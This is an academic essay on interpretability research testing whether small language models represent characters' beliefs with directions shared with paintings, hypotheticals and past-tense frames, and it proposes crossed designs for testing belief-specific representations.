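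Belief is often considered special because of *referential opacity*. Replacing one description of someone with another description of the same person can turn a true belief report into a false one, on at least one reading. In one of Fauconnier's examples, someone introduces the spy James Bond to Ursula as Earl Grey, a tea importer, and she finds him handsome. "Ursula thinks the tea importer is handsome" describes the man as she would. "Ursula thinks the spy is handsome" is about the same man, but she wouldn't agree with it. In a plain sentence like "The spy is tall", changing the description in this way doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

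Fauconnier explains opacity by the *Access Principle*, which allows a speaker to pick out something in one space by describing its counterpart in another. The speaker can describe the man either as Ursula believes him to be or as he really is. Speakers have the same choice when they describe pictures. "In the painting, the girl with brown eyes has green eyes" makes sense because "with brown eyes" describes the real girl. If Fauconnier is right, opacity is no reason to treat belief as a separate category.

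### Nine frames and one cup

Steele and colleagues used nine frames and sorted them into four classes. The sentences for the past and for reported speech in this table are illustrations.

| Class | Frame | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and speech | Belief | Anna believes the cup is green. |
| Attitudes and speech | Reported speech | Anna said the cup is green. |
| Possibility | Hypothetical | If things were different, the cup would be green. |
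| Possibility | Modal | Possibly, the cup is green. |
| Time | Past | In the past, the cup was green. |
| Time | Yesterday | Yesterday, the cup was green. |
| Fiction | Painting | In the painting, the cup is green. |
| Fiction | Film | In the movie, the cup is green. |
| Fiction | Dream | In the dream, the cup is green. |

Each item also stated a different real colour, as in "In reality, the cup is blue", with the two clauses in random order. Each item ended with "Consider the cup", which names the object but not its colour. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, which come from unrelated families. At the final word "cup", probes on Qwen recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the other colour with 94% (chance was 25%).

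Several controls rule out simpler explanations of the probes' success. Colour-free filler before the last sentence made it harder to rely on nearby words. In scenes with a cup and a bowl, a direction that separated painting from reality at the word "cup" also worked at "bowl", with 88% to 100% accuracy. Other items described someone's hair, wealth or height without mentioning colours. A direction that separated "in the movie" from "in reality" on some of these properties worked on the others with 83% accuracy in Qwen and 89% in Pythia, so it can't be a direction for colour.

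The signal for the frame could still be a direction for the phrase "in the movie", since a detector for those words would also work for any object and any property. Steele and colleagues address this with four wordings for each frame, but their probes predict the colour and don't test this signal.

The result was also less clear in scenes with two objects, where probes at the word "cup" recovered the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's. The cup's advantage was only 7 percentage points in Qwen and 9 in Pythia, and disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep a lasting record of each object's colours and looks them up again when they are needed, a process much like the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues described.

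### From a hypothetical to a belief

The central experiment uses distributed alignment search, which finds directions by how well copying activations along them changes the model's answer.

1. The researchers search for eight directions at the object's token, using hypothetical items such as "If things were different, the flower would be green". Copying the activation along these directions from a donor item should make the model name the hypothetical colour instead of the real one.
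2. They fix the eight directions and do no further training.
3. They copy along the same directions in belief items, such as "Alice believes the flower is green".
4. They count how often the answer changes to the believed colour. This share is the *flip rate*.
5. They repeat the test with eight random directions.

Some answers change even with random directions, so the raw flip rate overstates the transfer. Steele and colleagues correct for this with a *transfer index*:

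transfer index = (*f*_cross − *f*_random) / (*f*_within − *f*_random).

Here *f*_cross is the flip rate with directions from a different frame, *f*_within is the rate with directions from the same frame, and *f*_random is the rate with random directions. As with the cross-frame transfer of the value slot, 0 means the other frame's directions work no better than random ones, and 1 means they work as well as the frame's own. For example, rates of 83%, 100% and 37% give (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73. Before the tests, Steele and colleagues decided to count an index of at least 0.7 as a shared mechanism.

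| Model | Same frame | Different frame | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81% to 85% | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.885 | 0.882 to 0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79% to 84% | 0.711 | 0.662 to 0.741 |

All three averages meet the threshold of 0.7, though Qwen and Falcon3 each had at least one run below it. Steele and colleagues call the transfer in Falcon3 partial. Since the threshold is arbitrary, the comparison with random directions is more informative. Eight random directions changed only 28% to 38% of answers, so the searched directions carry something that the frames share. Four directions did nearly as well as eight in every model. Directions for the past also controlled answers about the future in 81% to 90% of cases, although the search did not use answers about the future.

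This test covered the belief, painting, hypothetical, modal and time frames. Reported speech, dreams and films appeared only in the probe experiments. None of the nine frames involved a sign, label or map, so the painting was the only object in this test that presented a claim.

### How the frames still differ

The same models also represent the frames differently to some extent. Steele and colleagues trained probes to separate one frame from reality and tested them on another frame. Across the three models, the probes scored 0.89 to 0.92 when the two frames belonged to the same class and 0.53 to 0.76 when they belonged to different classes. Chance is 0.5.

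This weak transfer between classes is compatible with the strong transfer in the table because the two methods select directions differently. A probe uses any difference between its two groups of sentences, including their wording, while the search keeps only directions that change the answer. Steele and colleagues compared the directions from reality to each of the other frames and found one large shared component, which accounted for about 40% of the variance, and several smaller ones that differed between frames.

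Frames in the same class of the first table also share wording. All three fictional frames begin "In the …", both frames about time use the past tense, and belief and reported speech both have a person's name and a verb. The frames could therefore cluster by grammar as easily as by meaning. Dreams are as mental as beliefs, but "In the dream" has the same grammatical form as "In the painting". The high average within the fictional class suggests that the models' representations of dreams are close to those of paintings and films, whereas a representation of minds would more naturally group dreams with beliefs.

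Belief grouped with reported speech. This could happen if the models marked claims that come from a person, or if they detected a name followed by a verb. Belief was no more separate from frames outside its class than the other frames were from frames outside theirs. In every model, probes transferred between belief and the hypothetical frame at least as well as between an average pair of classes. In the interchange tests, transfer between belief and the two possibility frames was 3 to 9 points better than the average between classes.

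Steele and colleagues treat this as positive support for Fauconnier, since formal semantics puts its deepest boundary around belief. They point out that their probes detected differences of 16 to 37 points between classes, so they would have detected a boundary of that size around belief. However, it isn't clear that formal semantics predicts a boundary that large. The boundary is supposed to follow from belief reports being *hyperintensional*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) explains that, in such reports, replacing a claim with another that is true in exactly the same possible worlds can change whether the whole sentence is true. For example, someone can believe that all woodchucks are woodchucks without believing that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs, even though both words name the same animal.

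But many philosophers argue that hypotheticals and fiction are hyperintensional too. "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared" seems false, and the version with "would not have cared" seems true. The standard theory makes both true because squaring the circle is impossible, so there is no possible world in which Hobbes did it. If those philosophers are right, formal semantics doesn't separate belief reports from hypotheticals and fiction either, and failing to find that separation in a language model can't decide between the two theories.

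The painting was a partial exception in the interchange tests. In all three models, directions from the painting controlled the other frames less well than directions from non-fictional frames did. This complicates the comparison of belief with non-mental reports, but it probably has little to do with minds, because the hypothetical and the past don't involve a mind either and their directions transferred well.

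The shared directions also account for only part of how the models produce an answer. In each model, Steele and colleagues found no overlap between the attention heads that did most to write the painted colour into the output and those that did most to write the real one. Across the other frames, the heads overlapped partly, in a pattern that varied between models. "One mechanism" therefore describes, at most, how these models select a frame, not everything they do with it afterwards.

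### Other wordings and combined frames

Steele and colleagues trained a router, the small subspace that selects a frame, on "In the painting, the cup is green" in Qwen2.5-3B. The router also worked on paraphrases with "shows", "depicts" and "according to", giving the painted colour in 98% to 100% of cases and never the donor's colour. This result parallels the transfer from "believes" to "reckons" and has a similar weakness. The paraphrases presumably still mention the painting, so a subspace that only detects that noun would also succeed. Nobody has tried the painting router on "According to Anna", which would keep the phrase but change the source from an object to a person.

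A sentence can also combine frames. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" combines belief with the past, and a description of a painting that someone believes to exist combines belief with depiction. Steele and colleagues first checked whether models interpret such sentences correctly. A capable model gave the right colour almost every time, except with "might". When the text said that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, and the question was which colour they might believe it to be, models put 40% to 96% of the probability on red.

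They then searched for the router of each combined frame and the router of the simpler frame inside it, mostly in instruction-trained models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The table's second column gives each router's effect on the other's questions as a share of its effect on its own questions. The third column gives the transfer between the value slots, the subspaces that hold the colour.

| Combined frame | Effect of each router on the other's questions | Transfer between value slots |
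|---|---|---|
| A past belief | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.90 |
| A painting of a photograph | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.93 |
| A photograph of a painting | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.885 |
| A painting inside a belief | 0.00 and 0.019 | 0.968 |

The frames in each pair share the place where the model holds the colour but have separate routers. This is true for a photograph of a painting, which involves no belief, as well as for a past belief, so separate routers for combined frames aren't specific to mental states. Steele and colleagues describe the model as creating a new router whenever a sentence builds a new space. They add that their method can't show whether the router for a past belief has one part for "past" and another for "belief". The search had to distinguish Alice's past belief from her present one, which differs only in time.

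In Qwen2.5-14B, Steele and colleagues compared beliefs about colour that the reader must infer from what a character saw with painted colours that the reader must infer from which source the painting depicts. Directions fitted to the inferred beliefs controlled the inferred painted colours almost completely (0.996, where 1 is full control). Directions fitted to stated colours reached only about 0.76, whether the colour in the new frame was stated or inferred. The model therefore seems to mark a colour as inferred in much the same way for a painting as for a mind, which counts against the view that inference from what a character saw is special to theory of mind. However, the comparison comes from one model and concerns the place where the colour is held, where one would expect frames to overlap.

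### Directions built by subtraction

Many studies build a belief direction by subtracting one average activation from another. Steele and colleagues tried this for the painting in Qwen2.5-3B, and the resulting direction did no better than chance. Adding it to the activations changed 48% of answers from the real colour to the painted one, while twenty random directions of the same size changed between 16% and 58%, with an average of 40%. The comparison is fair because the experimenters chose the most effective strength for every direction, including the random ones.

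It also shows that comparing against a single random direction can be misleading. In three draws under identical conditions, random directions changed from 2% to 57% of answers. An experimenter who drew only the 2% direction would have reported that the painting direction had a strong effect, while one who drew only the 57% direction would have reported that it had none.

Copying along directions gave the same picture.

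| Directions along which the researchers copied | Answers that changed to the painted colour |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3% |
| The difference between the averages | 58.3% |
| One direction found by search | 88.3% |
| Two directions found by search | 96.7% |
| Four directions found by search | 100% |

The two figures at the top are identical by coincidence in this run. Over three runs, the averages were 56% for a random direction and 59% for the subtracted direction. Steele and colleagues attribute the high rate for random directions to leakage, because copying from the donor at full strength transfers some of the painted colour along any direction.

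They suggest hand-built changes fail partly because they push the activations outside the range the model normally produces. Another likely reason is that subtraction keeps every difference between two sets of sentences, whether or not later layers use it. In the earlier worked example, the difference between "believes" and "in reality" was (0, 4, 1), where the 4 came from the verb and the 1 from the attitude of believing. If later layers use only the attitude, a push of length 1 along that direction moves the attitude component by 1/√17, or about 0.24. A search that rewards changed answers would find the attitude component directly.

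A changed answer after steering along a belief direction therefore means little without many random directions for comparison, each at its own best strength. Subtraction can work, however. Bortoletto and colleagues built their vector from average differences, and it improved answers about true and false beliefs together, which a random push is unlikely to do. The steering figures for the painting also come from layer 34 of Qwen's 36, and a vector added in the middle of a network has more layers in which to take effect.

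The other consequence concerns specificity. In a further comparison, a subtracted direction for a frame changed 39 points more answers in that frame than a random direction did, while one from another frame managed only 7 points more. Read on its own, this would suggest that each frame has its own mechanism, yet directions found by search transferred well. A researcher could thus subtract averages to get a belief direction, find that it barely affects answers about paintings, and wrongly conclude that it is specific to belief. What fails to transfer may only be the wording. (These two margins come from comparisons with single random directions, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.)

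### What a contrast with reality can miss

The evidence for shared directions is fairly strong but easy to overinterpret. Suppose a model marks each frame with two numbers. The first is 1 if the claim is about something other than present reality, and the second is 1 if the claim is attributed to someone's mind.

| Frame | Other than reality | Belongs to a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0 | 0 |
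| Painting | 1 | 0 |
| Anna's belief | 1 | 1 |

Suppose also that the model names the alternative colour whenever the first number is 1. A search on painting items will find the first number. Copying it will also control every answer about Anna's belief, so the transfer index will be 1. But this model does represent minds, because subtracting the painting's numbers from the belief's leaves (0, 1). The experiment does not test for this difference, because both frames differ from reality in the first number, which is enough to change the answer.

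The combined frames suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. When the search had to distinguish a past belief from a present one, neither of which is reality, it found routers that had no effect on each other. Whether two frames seem to share a router may therefore depend on which frames the search has to distinguish. A direct search for the difference between Anna's belief and a painting might well find separate routers too, a possibility Steele and colleagues leave open. In their companion study, belief and reality had separate routers. They reconcile that result with the shared router by saying that frames other than reality share a way of departing from it.

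The shared component might also reflect the words "in reality", which introduced the real colour every time. When Steele and colleagues varied this phrase in Qwen, the probes' transfer between frames hardly changed (0.626 and 0.606), and when they left it out, transfer improved (0.721). This is good evidence against this explanation for the probes, but Steele and colleagues don't report the same check for the interchange tests.

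A more serious possibility is that the eight directions encode the colour itself instead of selecting a frame. The search favoured any directions that made the donor's colour more likely, so it could have found either kind. Directions that encode a colour would also transfer between frames, as the value slot in the companion study did even between belief and reality. The companion study ruled this out for its routers by giving the donor a different colour, and Steele and colleagues did the same for the painting in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The answer changed to the item's own painted colour, and the donor's colour appeared at most 13% of the time, so the painting directions do select a frame. Steele and colleagues ran no such control on the transfer from hypotheticals to beliefs, on which the claim of a shared mechanism rests. They also did not remove the shared directions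 during ordinary runs, although they had done so with the belief and reality routers in the companion study.

### The models and the sentences

Qwen2.5-3B is an odd choice for studying how models represent belief, because its accuracy about an observer's belief in the companion study depended heavily on who painted last. It might treat "Anna believes" as just another label for a colour, while a larger model that follows characters' perspectives might process the phrase differently. Steele and colleagues reply that they used small models because they needed access to activations, and that GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 answer the same questions without errors. But correct answers don't show how a model produces them. The need for access also didn't prevent a test on somewhat larger models, since the companion study examined the internals of open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

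Each class has two frames, except fiction, which has three. With so few frames, one unusual phrase can change a class average considerably, and Steele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their precision.

None of the nine frames has a factive verb, and the design makes it hard to add one. Every item needs two colours, and nobody can know that a red cup is blue. If the cup were blue in both clauses, the answer would be the same whichever frame the model selected. Fauconnier's theory treats "know" differently from "believe". In an interview (Fauconnier, Leitão de Almeida and Lisboa Júnior, 2020, in *Semantics and Cognition*), Fauconnier describes presuppositions as floating up from the space where they arise into the spaces above it, until something blocks them. On that account, "Anna knows that the cup is blue" puts a blue cup both in Anna's space and in reality. A mechanism that handles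 "believes", "yesterday" and "in the painting" might therefore not handle "knows", even if Fauconnier is right about all of them.

All these tests also measure which colour the model names, not whether it reasons from that colour. Steele and colleagues show that the two differ, using a rule that sends blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one set of directions always changed the reported colour and never changed the recipient. Another set always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Pythia couldn't apply the rule.

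People attribute beliefs largely to predict what others will do. If Anna wants a blue cup and believes that this one is blue, she will reach for it, but a painting of a blue cup has no behaviour to predict. A model could use the same directions to name the colour in both cases and still treat Anna's belief differently when it predicts what she will do. The sorting rule involved a single frame and no beliefs, so nobody knows whether the directions that transfer between frames affect such predictions.

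The sentences also never give one thing two names, so they can't test referential opacity, the property that was supposed to make belief special. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this. A suitable test item would need a story like Ursula's, in which the spy and the tea importer are the same man but she doesn't know it. The model would have to treat "Ursula thinks the spy is handsome" differently depending on whether "the spy" is Ursula's description or the speaker's. The same experiment could use a painting of Bond dressed as a tea importer. Fauconnier's theory predicts that the two cases would work alike.

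## What would show that a representation is specific to belief

In small models, directions found using text about hypotheticals or paintings also control answers about beliefs. Whether such a direction could still be specific to belief depends on which of at least three meanings of "specific" is used, since a direction can satisfy one without the others.

### Three strengths of specificity

*Preferential specificity* means that a direction responds more to belief reports than to comparable non-mental reports. *Exclusive specificity* means that it responds only to belief reports. In practice, its response to anything else should be no larger than a random direction's, because almost any two sentences differ slightly along every direction. *Causal specificity* means that changing or removing the direction changes only the answers that depend on someone's belief.

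The brain region that Saxe and Kanwisher studied has a preference without exclusivity, since it also responded, though less strongly, to old photographs.

A direction could also respond only to belief and have no causal role. If it were active only after belief reports but no later layer used it, a probe would classify every sentence correctly, yet removing the direction would not change the model's output. Something like this may happen at the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A probe there distinguishes belief from reality perfectly, but Steele and colleagues point out that the value slot, which controls the answer from that position, doesn't carry the distinction.

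A direction could be causally specific to belief without being more active for belief than for other things. Suppose it is equally active whenever a person is mentioned, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "Anna painted the cup blue", but the model uses it only to find the right person when a question concerns a belief. Removing it would damage only the model's answers about beliefs.

No belief direction has passed a full test of causal specificity. Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B and found that its performance on questions about beliefs collapsed, but they don't report testing the altered model on non-mental representations such as paintings.

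Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides theories of mental content along similar lines. On some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, and on others, whatever it leads the system to act on. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough by itself. Preferential and exclusive specificity concern information, and causal specificity concerns use, so a convincing case for a belief direction needs evidence of both kinds.

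*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a model has beliefs of its own. The representation should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to get right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. These standards adapt fairly well to beliefs that a model attributes to a character, but they don't test whether a representation is specific to belief. A value slot could hold the colour Anna believes an object to be, keep it under rephrasing, work for materials as well as colours, and control the answer, but also do the same for an object shown in a painting.

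Their reason for using several standards does apply to belief probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) retested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences, and a belief probe can just as easily learn something that coincides with belief.

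### The argument from shared mechanisms

The transfer results suggest a sceptical argument about belief directions.

1. Copying activations along certain directions changes a model's answers about Anna's belief.
2. Copying along the same directions changes its answers about a painting almost as much.
3. The directions therefore carry only what beliefs and paintings have in common.
4. What beliefs and paintings have in common is not belief.
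5. The directions therefore don't represent belief.
6. Researchers have found no other directions that treat belief differently from paintings.
7. The model therefore doesn't represent belief.

Steele and colleagues conclude only that belief has no privileged status in the models. The sceptical argument has a stronger conclusion, and each of its main steps has a gap.

The search usually returns several directions, so even when the same set controls answers in two frames, some of its directions may be specific to one frame. In Pythia-2.8b, a single direction was enough to control answers about the painting completely. But when Steele and colleagues reduced the number of directions to two, the transfer index between frames fell by 0.22 in Pythia and 0.14 in Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that the two directions depended partly on something other frames don't use. Falcon3-3B showed no such drop.

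A similar mixture exists in Broca's area, in the front of the brain. Neuroscientists disputed for decades whether the area is specialised for language or serves many tasks. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, analysed each person's brain separately and found regions that serve many tasks next to language-specific regions that averaging over the whole area would have hidden.

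The claim that the common element "is not belief" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the element isn't specific to belief, or that it plays no part in representing belief. A general marker for frames could be part of how a model represents beliefs without being reserved for them, just as the word "relative" applies to aunts without distinguishing them from cousins.

Human reasoning about beliefs may rely partly on processes that are not specific to belief. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* (Schurz and Perner, 2015) compared nine theories with the results of imaging studies that used six kinds of task. Leslie's proposed mechanism for attributing beliefs and desires should not be needed to judge someone's feelings from a photograph of their eyes, yet both of the regions that might contain it responded to that task. Perner's own account attributes false-belief reasoning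 partly to a general capacity for handling differences in perspective, which people also use for false signs and questions of identity. It predicted activity in part of the parietal lobe for false beliefs and, more tentatively, for judgements of character, but not for three of the other tasks, and the results matched these predictions.

This is moderate support at best, since Perner co-wrote both the theory and the evaluation. The false-belief studies also used old photographs as the comparison, so they didn't test the claim about signs. But if the account is right, people use the same capacity for beliefs and signs, and nobody would conclude that people therefore don't represent beliefs.

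A sceptic could fairly object that a general marker combined with "Anna" is too low a standard for representing Anna's belief, because the same combination would also fit what Anna *says*, even when she is lying. To meet this objection, the combination would have to distinguish what she believes from what she says when she lies.

A failure to find a difference may only reflect a weak test. In *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009) used higher-resolution imaging to compare brain activity during stories about minds with activity during shifts of attention. They found two regions where earlier work had seemed to show one.

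Sample size also matters. Steele and colleagues estimated each rate of transfer between frames from 160 items. If two such rates are both 80%, the 95% confidence interval for their difference is about plus or minus 9 points. Ruling out a difference of more than 5 points would take about 490 items per rate, and more if the items share a few templates.

The argument does show, more narrowly, that directions that change answers about paintings are not causally specific to belief. To find out whether the model contains something else that is, researchers have to compare belief with other frames directly.

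### A crossed design

Four sentences separately vary the source of a claim and the speaker's commitment to it. Two short stories add a belief and a false sign without using a verb such as "believes" or "says". The sentences about the guard, the sign and the records each have eight words, and the stories each have 17.

Suppose a researcher has found a candidate belief direction using "believes". She measures each item's position along it at the final full stop, on a scale where "In reality the door is green" scores 0 and the sentence with "believes" scores 1. The invented numbers below show roughly what to expect if the direction detects particular words, marks any frame other than reality, or represents belief.

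| Item | Words | Any frame | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard believes that the door is green. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The guard knows that the door is green. | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The sign says that the door is green. | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The records prove that the door is green. | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The guard saw the door while it was green and left before a painter turned it red. | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
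| The guard slept while a painter turned the door red but left up its "Green Door" sign. | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A detector for "believes" responds a little to "knows" because the two words probably have similar vectors. A marker for frames other than reality responds weakly to "knows" and "prove", which present the claim as real. A representation of belief responds slightly to the sign, which hints at its author's belief. ("Prove" isn't factive, but that doesn't matter in affirmative sentences.)

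The researcher can then calculate four contrasts:

source = (believes + knows)/2 − (says + prove)/2

factivity = (believes + says)/2 − (knows + prove)/2

interaction = (believes − knows) − (says − prove)

stories = guard's belief − sign.

| Contrast | Words | Any frame | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Factivity | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
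| Stories | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

A large interaction means that replacing "believes" with "knows" changes the score much more than replacing "says" with "proves". This would normally suggest a word detector, but the model might instead represent *mere* belief, a state that someone has only when she could be wrong. Scores of 1.0 for "believes" and 0.1 for the other three sentences would give an interaction of 0.9. The stories can distinguish the two explanations, because a representation of mere belief should produce a high score for the guard who left early and a word detector should not.

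The stories are also needed because a detector for mental-state verbs in general might score 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on the four sentences, which is almost exactly what a representation of belief would score.

Chalmers argues that interpreting a system requires reading its attitudes as well as their contents, because believing that a disaster has happened is very different from having it as a goal. He adds that probes for belief-like states don't obviously extend to goals. The same distinction applies to characters, which suggests one more test sentence, "The guard hopes that the door is green." This sentence has a person, a mental state and the same content, but it doesn't say that the guard believes the door is green. A direction for belief should score perhaps 0.2 on it, and a direction for mental states in general about 0.9.

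### Transfer between the cells

The same materials can be used to test whether a direction selects beliefs when the model answers. Each item contains two conflicting claims, such as "The guard believes that the door is green. The sign says that the door is red." The model normally answers a question about the sign with "red". The researcher searches for directions that change this answer to "green" when copied from a question about someone's belief in another scene. The other scene uses different colours, as in the router experiments.

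Neither sentence presents its claim as reality, so a general marker for frames other than reality would not distinguish them. The model could still tell them apart by tracking the word "guard". To rule this out, she tests the directions on people and objects absent from the search, such as a nurse and a label.

The test can include the "knows" cell because what a nurse knows, though always true, can conflict with an incorrect label. It can also include "prove" when the person with the belief is wrong. The table gives invented but plausible percentages of answers that change to the person's colour, including 30% for random directions.

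| Person's claim against the other claim | Words | Any frame | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believes" against "says" | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| "Knows" against "says" | 45% | 30% | 90% |
| "Believes" against "prove" | 85% | 30% | 90% |
| A belief from a story against a sign, with no such verbs | 30% | 30% | 85% |

The transfer index from "believes" to "knows" is (45 − 30)/(95 − 30) = 0.23 for the word detector and (90 − 30)/(95 − 30) = 0.92 for belief. For the stories, the indices are 0 and 0.85. A general frame marker has no meaningful index, because the directions don't work even for "believes" against "says".

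If the directions select beliefs, they should not help the model choose between two beliefs. In an item where the nurse thinks the door is green and the porter thinks it is red, copying "belief" doesn't determine whose belief to follow. If the directions did help the model choose, that would suggest they carry a person's identity or position in the text.

### Chance, verbs and length

The baseline for the causal test comes from many random subspaces of the same size. To get a baseline for the scores, the researcher can compute the four contrasts along a thousand random directions and count how many give a source effect as large as the candidate's. Some will give a fairly large effect because "guard" and "sign" are different words, and their representations differ across much of the space.

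She should also calculate the contrasts using verbs that were not in the search, such as "reckons" and "suspects". The word detector's score would fall from 1.0 to perhaps 0.3 on these verbs, while the score for a representation of belief would stay near 0.9.

More sentences can't make up for too few verbs. Suppose the standard deviation between verbs in the same cell is 0.3. With one verb per cell, the interaction has a standard error of 0.6, even with thousands of sentences. With four verbs per cell it is 0.3, and with 16 it is 0.15. Finding no interaction with one verb per cell is therefore very weak evidence that there is none. Large differences between verbs are realistic, given how much the accuracy of the models that Nguyen and Salim tested varied across 18 expressions. English may not have 16 good verbs for "The records … that", which would limit the precision of this part of the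 design.

The sentences being compared should also match in length, since irrelevant text can shift activations by itself. This design uses "the guard" instead of "Anna" so that the descriptions of people and objects have the same number of words. A model may still split "believes" into more tokens than "says", so the researcher should count tokens for each model and drop the items that don't match.

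### Predicting what the believer will do

The tests so far cover only which claim a source presents, not what the believer will do. Chalmers suggests that a link between belief, desire and action is part of what it is to believe something: someone who wants a result will do what she believes will bring it about. A model that represents the guard's belief as a belief should combine it with her desires to predict her actions.

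| | She wants to use a green door | She wants to avoid green doors |
|---|---|---|
| She believes that the door is green | She goes through | She turns back |
| She believes that the door is red | She turns back | She goes through |

Neither the belief nor the desire predicts the action by itself. Changing the represented belief from green to red should reverse the predicted action in both columns, but in opposite directions. An intervention that just makes "goes through" more likely would fail in one of them.

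As a control, the researcher can change what a sign says when the guard hasn't read it. This should change the answer to a question about the sign but not the guard's action. If the same directions change what the sign says and also make the guard turn back, either the model doesn't separate what the sign says from what the guard believes, or the directions encode more than they were meant to isolate.

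In Steele and colleagues' sorting task, the directions for the reported colour didn't reliably control what the model inferred from that colour. A researcher who finds no effect on the guard's action should therefore also fit directions to the predicted action and test whether they change the stated belief.

Direct questions may also overestimate how well a model tracks belief. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two patients with damage at the left temporo-parietal junction who failed to take another person's belief into account unless someone explicitly asked what that person thought or would do. A model might likewise predict the guard's action when asked but fail to use her belief when continuing the story, so the experiment should include both direct questions and story continuations.

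Testing whether a state predicts action distinguishes states that guide behaviour from claims that are only displayed, but it doesn't separate minds from all machines. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat has a representation of the temperature and a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. Whether a direction that also responds to the thermostat is specific to belief depends on how broadly one uses the word "belief".

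### One person under two names

Another test uses referential opacity. Suppose the guard believes that Ms Park is in the lobby but doesn't know that Ms Park is the building inspector. The guard wouldn't agree that the inspector is in the lobby.

Early language models had trouble with this kind of dependence on context. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained models on an artificial language of logical formulas. When each expression meant the same thing in every context, a probe on one model predicted whether two formulas were equivalent with 98.8% accuracy. When meanings depended on context, accuracy fell to 79.9%. In English, they found no sign that the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT represented referential opacity. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the result mainly shows that researchers can test for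 opacity without relying on a model's answers.

Non-mental reports can also block the substitution. If a sign says that Ms Park is in the lobby, it may be wrong to report that the sign says the inspector is there. The substitution fails for a different reason here, because the content of the sign depends on the words printed on it and not on what anyone has learned. If someone tells the guard that Ms Park is the inspector, the guard will come to believe that the inspector is in the lobby, but the content of the sign will stay the same.

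We can combine that difference with the action test. Suppose the guard always tidies her desk when she believes the inspector is in the building, and she has just seen Ms Park come in.

| What the guard has learned | What she does | What the sign says |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Ms Park's job | Leaves the desk as it is | Ms Park is in the lobby |
| Ms Park is the inspector | Tidies the desk | Ms Park is in the lobby |

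The question of whether she believes that the inspector is in the lobby is ambiguous. Using an action also avoids this ambiguity, because she tidies her desk only if she herself would describe Ms Park as the inspector.

A researcher could take the version in which the guard learns who Ms Park is and copy its activations, along the candidate directions, into the version in which the guard doesn't. If those directions are specific to belief, the model should then predict that the guard tidies the desk, and its answer about the sign should stay the same. As a further control, the researcher could state Ms Park's job in the narration of both versions, so that only the guard's information differs.

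This case also limits how far Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard applies to attributed beliefs. They require a belief to stay the same when a sentence describes the same state of affairs in other words. But until the guard learns that Ms Park is the inspector, replacing "Ms Park" with "the inspector" should change the result. A direction that gave the same result for both before then would be tracking who is in the lobby rather than how the guard thinks of that person.
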